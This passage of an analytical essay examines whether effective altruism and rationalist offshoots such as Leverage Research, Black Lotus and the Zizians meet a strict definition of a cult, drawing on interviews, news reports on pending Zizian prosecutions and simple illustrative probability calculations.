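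Fran's own explanation goes further than those findings. She blames misogyny, too much focus on what the man had intended, and colleagues who deferred to the chief executive and the lawyers instead of speaking up. Robinson, the chief executive, apologised on the forum and did not dispute that the Centre had made serious mistakes. He said that the man had written the document to complain about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had concentrated on those complaints and missed the harm in the rest.

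By then the man had left, and the Centre had hired an experienced human resources manager, begun training staff and written a policy on mixing professional and personal life. It also agreed to a settlement without a confidentiality clause, which surprised Fran's lawyer. Forum readers upvoted her post to a score of 683 and received it more kindly than they had Gopalakrishnan's in 2022.

Fran doubts that another policy will help. The Centre had already rewritten its harassment policy after the earlier scandal, and several of the people who received the document were the ones staff were supposed to report harassment to. Robinson agrees that ordinary training won't be enough. Fran says she still likes effective altruism, and she and her partner gave $500 of the settlement to GiveWell's top charities.

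## Testing the charge against the movement and its offshoots

The Centre for Effective Altruism failed Fran badly as an employer, but plenty of employers that nobody calls cults have failed people in similar ways. A cult in the strict sense controls its members through unaccountable authority, coercive persuasion and exploitation. It usually also controls what they know and makes it hard for them to leave. The movement as a whole fits this definition much less well than a few small groups close to it or to the rationalist community.

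### Authority and information

Effective altruism has no leader who can give orders. Zachary Robinson couldn't stop Manifund from hiring Caroline Ellison, and MacAskill and Singer can't tell anyone where to give or what to believe. The better evidence of unaccountable authority is financial. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the movement's work, and ordinary members have no vote on how it spends. 80,000 Hours likewise turned to AI without consulting the people who had come to the movement through its website. A funder can close a project, but it can't tell members whom to marry or what to read, and many charities depend on a foundation in the same way. A funder has more personal power over members whose salaries it pays.

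The boards of Effective Ventures hired outside lawyers and banned one of their own former directors, which would be surprising in a group whose leaders answer to nobody. But they acted after TIME published its investigation, so some of the accountability came from outside.

A writer with no formal position can also dominate a group, and the obvious candidate among the rationalists is Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025), Brennan writes that Yudkowsky has stayed out of community building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan belongs to the community and may judge Yudkowsky generously.

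The evidence mostly counts against the claim that the movement controls its members' access to information. Members argue on a public forum, and most can turn to newspapers, relatives and colleagues outside the movement. The advice in 2011 to let only "hardcore members" hear about existential risk was an attempt to mislead newcomers, but they could have found members discussing it by searching online. Fear of funders is a more serious problem, because someone who reads everything effective altruists publish can still miss what they were afraid to write. Universities have this problem too, and it falls well short of Lifton's milieu control, in which a doubting member has nobody else to ask.

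### Persuasion and exploitation

The best evidence for coercive persuasion is Banerjee's account of his first retreat. He describes real social pressure, but the same pressure exists in student politics, and he doesn't mention forced confession or punishment.

The movement's disagreements count against the charge that it is a cult. If it could reliably impose beliefs, its members should agree on its most important question, but those surveyed in 2024 split a hypothetical budget fairly evenly between the far future and people alive today. The pressure might work only on the most engaged members, who do rate AI risk higher than others do. The surveys can't rule that out, but those members also include the people who wrote the harshest internal critiques.

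The movement does worst on exploitation because of what some influential men did with their position. The findings against Owen Cotton-Barratt are the best-documented case, though some of the allegations in TIME were worse. The pledge is not exploitative, since donors choose the charity and can stop. Lifton meant something more organised, in which leaders live off their recruits. The evidence shows that individuals behaved badly and institutions were slow to stop them, but not that the movement exists for those individuals' benefit or that its members approve.

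### Leaving

Anyone can leave effective altruism by no longer turning up. The number who leave is hard to measure because the movement has no list of members and people who leave tend to stop answering its surveys. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of 1,000 committed members loses 10 per cent of those remaining each year. After five years about 590 are left (1,000 × 0.9⁵), and a survey that reaches only them will show everybody still involved. A better method is to take a list of names from one year, such as the attendees of a conference, and find out what each person is doing five years later. Pledge records have a similar problem, because a donor who stops reporting her gifts may still be giving.

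Even a reliable figure for how many members leave would be hard to interpret. If half left within five years, the movement could hardly be trapping most of its members, though it might still trap the few who depended on it most. If nearly everyone stayed, it could be because they were afraid to leave or because they liked being members.

People who have left describe different experiences. The former Leaf student who wrote in Cherwell reported no trouble leaving. Fran left her job at the Centre but still liked effective altruism, while Torres became one of the movement's fiercest opponents. Many of the people who now call themselves AI safety researchers seem to have dropped the label without a quarrel. None of these people needed permission, but people who felt unable to leave would be less likely to write about their experience.

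The milder harm is to members who get their job, home and friends from the same circle. Suppose a member has a 10 per cent chance each year of falling out with her employer, the same chance with her housemates and the same with her friends. If these are three unconnected groups, her chance of losing all three in one year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they are the same people, it is one in ten, which gives her a strong reason to avoid a quarrel even when she is right.

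Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same organisation. She thinks one major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. A programmer with savings and a family who would take her in can treat an EA group house as a pleasant place to live. Someone on a small grant who has fallen out with her parents would find it much harder to push back or leave, even under the same rules.

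The movement as a whole is not a cult in the strict sense, though it contains some high-demand groups and has let influential people get away with too much. Leaving can be hard for the minority of members who have built their whole lives inside it.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research looks much more like the cult that critics describe. It was an independent research organisation whose many small groups worked on projects ranging from writing about the broad course of human history to developing a cryptocurrency called Reserve. Much of its work was in psychology. Its "Connection Theory" was meant to explain how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fit together. Staff drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then said what she "really" believed.

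Brennan, who spoke to ten people associated with Leverage and similar groups, explains that this went wrong when people began to act on the simple model of the mind that the charts gave them. Someone who was only irritated with her partner that week might report that she did not love him, and end the relationship. Some groups held "debugging" sessions that lasted six hours or more. A trainer would break a colleague down, then lie awake with panic attacks from the trainer's own sessions.

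Leverage's researchers later took up bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass from one mind to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Many of them came to believe that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious, and even deciding whose turn it was to get groceries meant accommodating someone's belief in magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

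Leverage's researchers became dependent on the organisation without being physically confined. They lived together, which saved money, and usually made friends and dated within the organisation. Leverage provided their meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when the debugging brought on a mental health crisis. Some who left found themselves helpless in the outside world. The research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so people in the healthier groups couldn't see what was happening in the others.

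Yet the interviewees were clear that there was no single wrongdoer. In the worst groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator, while other groups stayed basically normal to the end. Leverage had strong barriers to leaving, much secrecy and, in places, something close to coercive persuasion, but these accounts don't describe the all-powerful leader in Lifton's definition. The British writer Ian Leslie, discussing Brennan's essay, likens the debugging to Scientology and says the group literally aimed to take over the world, but those descriptions fit some of Leverage's groups far better than others.

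Some staff describe better experiences. Olli Payne moved from New York to the Bay Area in April 2018 and went to several effective altruism meetups, then to parties after an EA Global conference, including one at Leverage's apartment. In June Payne attended a workshop run by Paradigm, an organisation linked to Leverage, found its tools "incredibly useful" and began to look for a job at Leverage. Payne worked at Paradigm from August 2019 to April 2020. Payne's account doesn't refute the others, because experiences differed so much between groups. But it shows that someone could move from effective altruism's social circles into Leverage's within a few months, so effective altruists can't treat Leverage as purely a rationalist matter.

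### Black Lotus

Black Lotus fits the strict definition better, although it was only a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, taught a system meant to help members cut through social norms and take charge of their lives, based partly on the role-playing game *Mage: The Ascension*. Because he supposedly understood the system best, he had a lot of control over the people who followed it. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist, and the accusations against the group include sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. Brennan gathered these allegations and recollections years later.

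One of his methods shows how a leader can manipulate people without threatening them. When a follower objected to something he had done, Dill asked several others for their opinion and sent whichever of them agreed with him to talk to the objector. Suppose each follower has a 30 per cent chance of taking his side. If he asks four, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 per cent

The objector then hears from a friend who sincerely thinks Dill is right, and never learns about the three who thought he was wrong. The trick works only while she relies on Dill to choose who talks to her.

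The interviewee who suffered most from Dill's teaching was hurt more by its cynicism than by the sex or the drugs. Dill taught that people are selfish and do everything for hidden reasons, and he picked apart the motives of anyone outside the group whom others respected. It took that interviewee a long time to trust people again. Another member had been stuck in a dead-end job until Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He ran a team of a dozen people for sixteen hours a day, and he was good at it. Both accounts can be true, and the second helps to explain why people stayed.

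### The Zizians

The Zizians are by far the most violent of these groups, and outsiders gave them the name. It comes from Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger whom the authorities describe as the leader. According to the Associated Press, the members are bright young computer scientists with radical views on AI, gender identity and the treatment of animals. WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), which carries one of the agency's reports, counts six deaths linked to the group:

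- One member died in 2022 during an attack on the group's landlord in California, who survived.
- Michelle Zajko's parents, Richard and Rita, were shot dead at home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve that year.
- Somebody killed the landlord, Curtis Lind, in January 2025. Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder.
- Three days later the border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shootout in Vermont.

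The deaths are not disputed, but courts have yet to rule on much of the rest. In February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that none of their cases had gone to trial. Two of the seven were charged over the 2022 attack on Lind.

Teresa Youngblut is accused of opening fire on the agents in Vermont. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* says that officers had been watching her and Bauckholt for several days, after a hotel employee saw them carrying guns and wearing tactical gear. She has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyer sees reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the police accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). Vermont Business Magazine's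 *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) adds that the defence had waited 18 months and received only limited evidence. The judge was also worried about the delay and held the first hearing in over a year in September, with another set for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Zajko with her parents' murder only in June 2026. They say she bought a gun and disposable phones in the weeks before, left her own phone in Vermont that night, and later kept a list of mistakes, such as failing to pick up the shell casings. Two casings from the house matched a gun fired at her home in Vermont, which police have never found. "We don't have a smoking gun," the district attorney said, according to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026). He believes a second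 person was in the house but doesn't know who. Zajko denies the killings and has suggested in court filings that her father shot her mother and then himself.

Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the deaths (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In November 2026 she won permission to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Her earlier lawyers said she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

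Police called the Zizians a cult from the start. In February 2025, a landowner found LaSota, Zajko and a third member living in box trucks, and a Maryland trooper wrote of the "Zizians Cult" after arresting them. The evidence for that label is thinner than the violence suggests. People who joined tended to cut off their old friends and vanish from the internet for months. But Brennan knows of no former members, so nobody has described from the inside how LaSota treated her followers, or whether she led them. Snyder seems to have had little contact with her beyond reading her blog. If he killed Lind, he did so without anyone near him to control what he ate, read or heard. The Zizians may therefore be closer to a violent political sect than to the cults Lifton describes.

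Their link to effective altruism is also loose. In *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a hostile article for a right-wing site, Ngo says that the group emerged from the Bay Area's rationalists and effective altruists and lists effective altruism among its beliefs. Ngo also puts the number of deaths at eight, two more than the Associated Press. The group did draw on the social world of these two communities, but most rationalists are appalled by it, and no one has shown that either community ran or funded it.

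### How Brennan explains the offshoots

Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan's explanation begins with Yudkowsky's Sequences, which seem to promise that someone has worked out an art of thinking, and that anyone who learns it can solve their problems and join the few who will shape humanity's future. This attracts people who want a trustworthy authority to perfect them and give them a part in a grand plan. But they find a community of ordinary people who hold vegan barbecues. People who are ill, poor or estranged from their families need this promise most, and have the least other support when someone else offers to fulfill it.

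Two habits that rationalists admire add to the danger. "Taking ideas seriously" means working out everything that follows from a belief and acting on it. "Agency" means pursuing one's goals even when that involves breaking rules. Both served rationalists well when they took COVID-19 and AI seriously before most people did. But someone who acts on an unusual theory can't rely on habits that other people developed by learning from their mistakes.

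The Zizians are the extreme case. Many academics treat a cult's doctrines as excuses for control that really works through isolation or threats. Brennan disagrees, and argues that the Zizians turned to violence because they believed a version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which one should always escalate when threatened. The theory has some logic. If everyone knows that you will fight at any cost, nobody gains by threatening you. But suppose that giving in to a threat costs you 10 and fighting costs 1,000. A policy of always fighting pays only if it prevents more than 99 per cent of the threats you would otherwise face, because

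1 per cent × 1,000 = 10

A border agent making a traffic stop has never read the blog, so the policy can't deter him. Assuming that it could would be a harmless mistake in a seminar.

Brennan's confidence about the motive is hard to reconcile with the admission, a few lines earlier, that anything written about the group's internal life is speculative. The Zizians argued for this theory for years before the violence, which is good evidence that they believed it but weaker evidence of why someone fired a gun on a particular evening. The defendants deny the crimes.

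The most useful part of the essay compares groups that shared the same ideas. Brennan asked people what they had done all day. Members of the bad groups remembered talking endlessly about psychology and one another, including tense ten-hour conversations about what it meant that someone had eaten the last chip. Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, had learned to drive, got programming jobs and once scrambled about thirty eggs in a wok. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, and got out of bed because he believed the future of the universe depended on it. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. He was as vulnerable as many people in the bad groups and just as sincere, but his housemates helped him become independent.

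The same pattern appeared inside Leverage, where the people developing a cryptocurrency stayed saner than those who debugged each other's thinking. Working on something outside the group lets its members find out when they are wrong. The Center for Applied Rationality also teaches people to change how they think, but it tested most of its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to help.

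Brennan may have part of the causation backwards. Housemates who already distrust each other will spend ten hours discussing a chip, so the long conversations could be a symptom of the trouble. Brennan also chose the groups after learning how they had turned out, and knew many of the interviewees well, including former partners and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. Knowing them got Brennan franker answers than a stranger would have had, but also makes it harder to be detached.

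### What the small groups took with them

The small groups took their ideas from the wider community, but their isolation was largely their own doing. Most rationalists and effective altruists have jobs in which outsiders can judge their work, and friends who would notice if they started talking about demons. Leverage took responsibility for its researchers' work, housing, therapy and friendships, and Dill decided which of his followers an objector heard from.

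The ideas still mattered. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists learn to distrust mainstream experts and decide to work things out for themselves. Some can't do this well, she said, and hand their thinking over to somebody else, "but not to the typical authorities". Brennan says that effective altruists also defer to one another, but that this only leads to badly thought-out opinions about charities. That understates the harm, because members also deferred to one another's good opinion of Sam Bankman-Fried and suffered badly for it.

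Several interviewees blamed consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong. Dill convinced some of his followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that was true, curing him was worth any amount of their time, money or sex. This argument has the same form as the expected-value arguments for AI safety, in which a large enough benefit justifies any sacrifice. Dill's argument fails because his followers had no good evidence that the benefit existed. Long arguments are also fragile. If each of ten steps is independently 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Brennan therefore recommends "ethical injunctions", or things one shouldn't do even with a very good argument for doing them, such as murder.

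Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within a few years may find it hard to care about nursing or writing novels, and most people lack the skills for AI research. Brennan describes some of them drifting between small grants and badly run charities, while the unlucky ones join a group that promises to fix whatever in their minds is holding them back. Believing that so much is at stake can also make every detail feel important. A person familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that the group would treat a gunfight with the police and an argument about the dishes as much the same.

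Wider communities can make a group's isolation worse by shunning it. Leverage's staff had to defend or apologise for their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party, so they went to fewer. Brennan advises people to keep seeing a friend who has joined such a group and to let her talk about things other than the group. Calling her group a cult to her face may isolate her further, even if the label is accurate.

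### How many bad groups one should expect

It is impossible to say whether half a dozen strange groups is a lot for one community without knowing how many appear elsewhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". A murder with a theory behind it gets more press coverage than the killing of a landlord over unpaid rent.

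Nobody has good figures for how often similar communities produce bad groups, and an invented example shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose the rationalist community has had 5,000 active members for 15 years, or 75,000 person-years, and has produced six bad groups. If similar communities produce one for every 10,000 person-years, one would expect 7.5, so six would be slightly better than normal. If they produce one for every 50,000, one would expect only 1.5. The chance of getting six or more by luck would then be about one in 220, and something about the rationalists would need explaining. The result also depends on who counts as a member. Including everyone who reads LessWrong would make the community's record look much better.

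The right comparison is with similar people rather than the whole population. Rationalists are often young, many are far from home, and many live in the Bay Area, where people were forming intense groups to explore the mind long before LessWrong. Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat centre on the Californian coast, and Circling, a practice in which people talk about how they are experiencing one another. A fair test would count bad groups among people of the same age in the same city who had joined a start-up, a meditation centre or a strict church. It would also have to search the other communities as thoroughly as journalists and the rationalists themselves have searched this one. Comparing rationalists in the Bay Area with those in other cities would help to separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of the place.

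All six deaths are linked to one small group, so they are closer to a single observation than to six. They show that people who started from rationalist ideas could end up in a group that the authorities connect with several killings. They don't establish how often this happens, and they are even weaker evidence about the malaria donors and AI researchers who never met LaSota.
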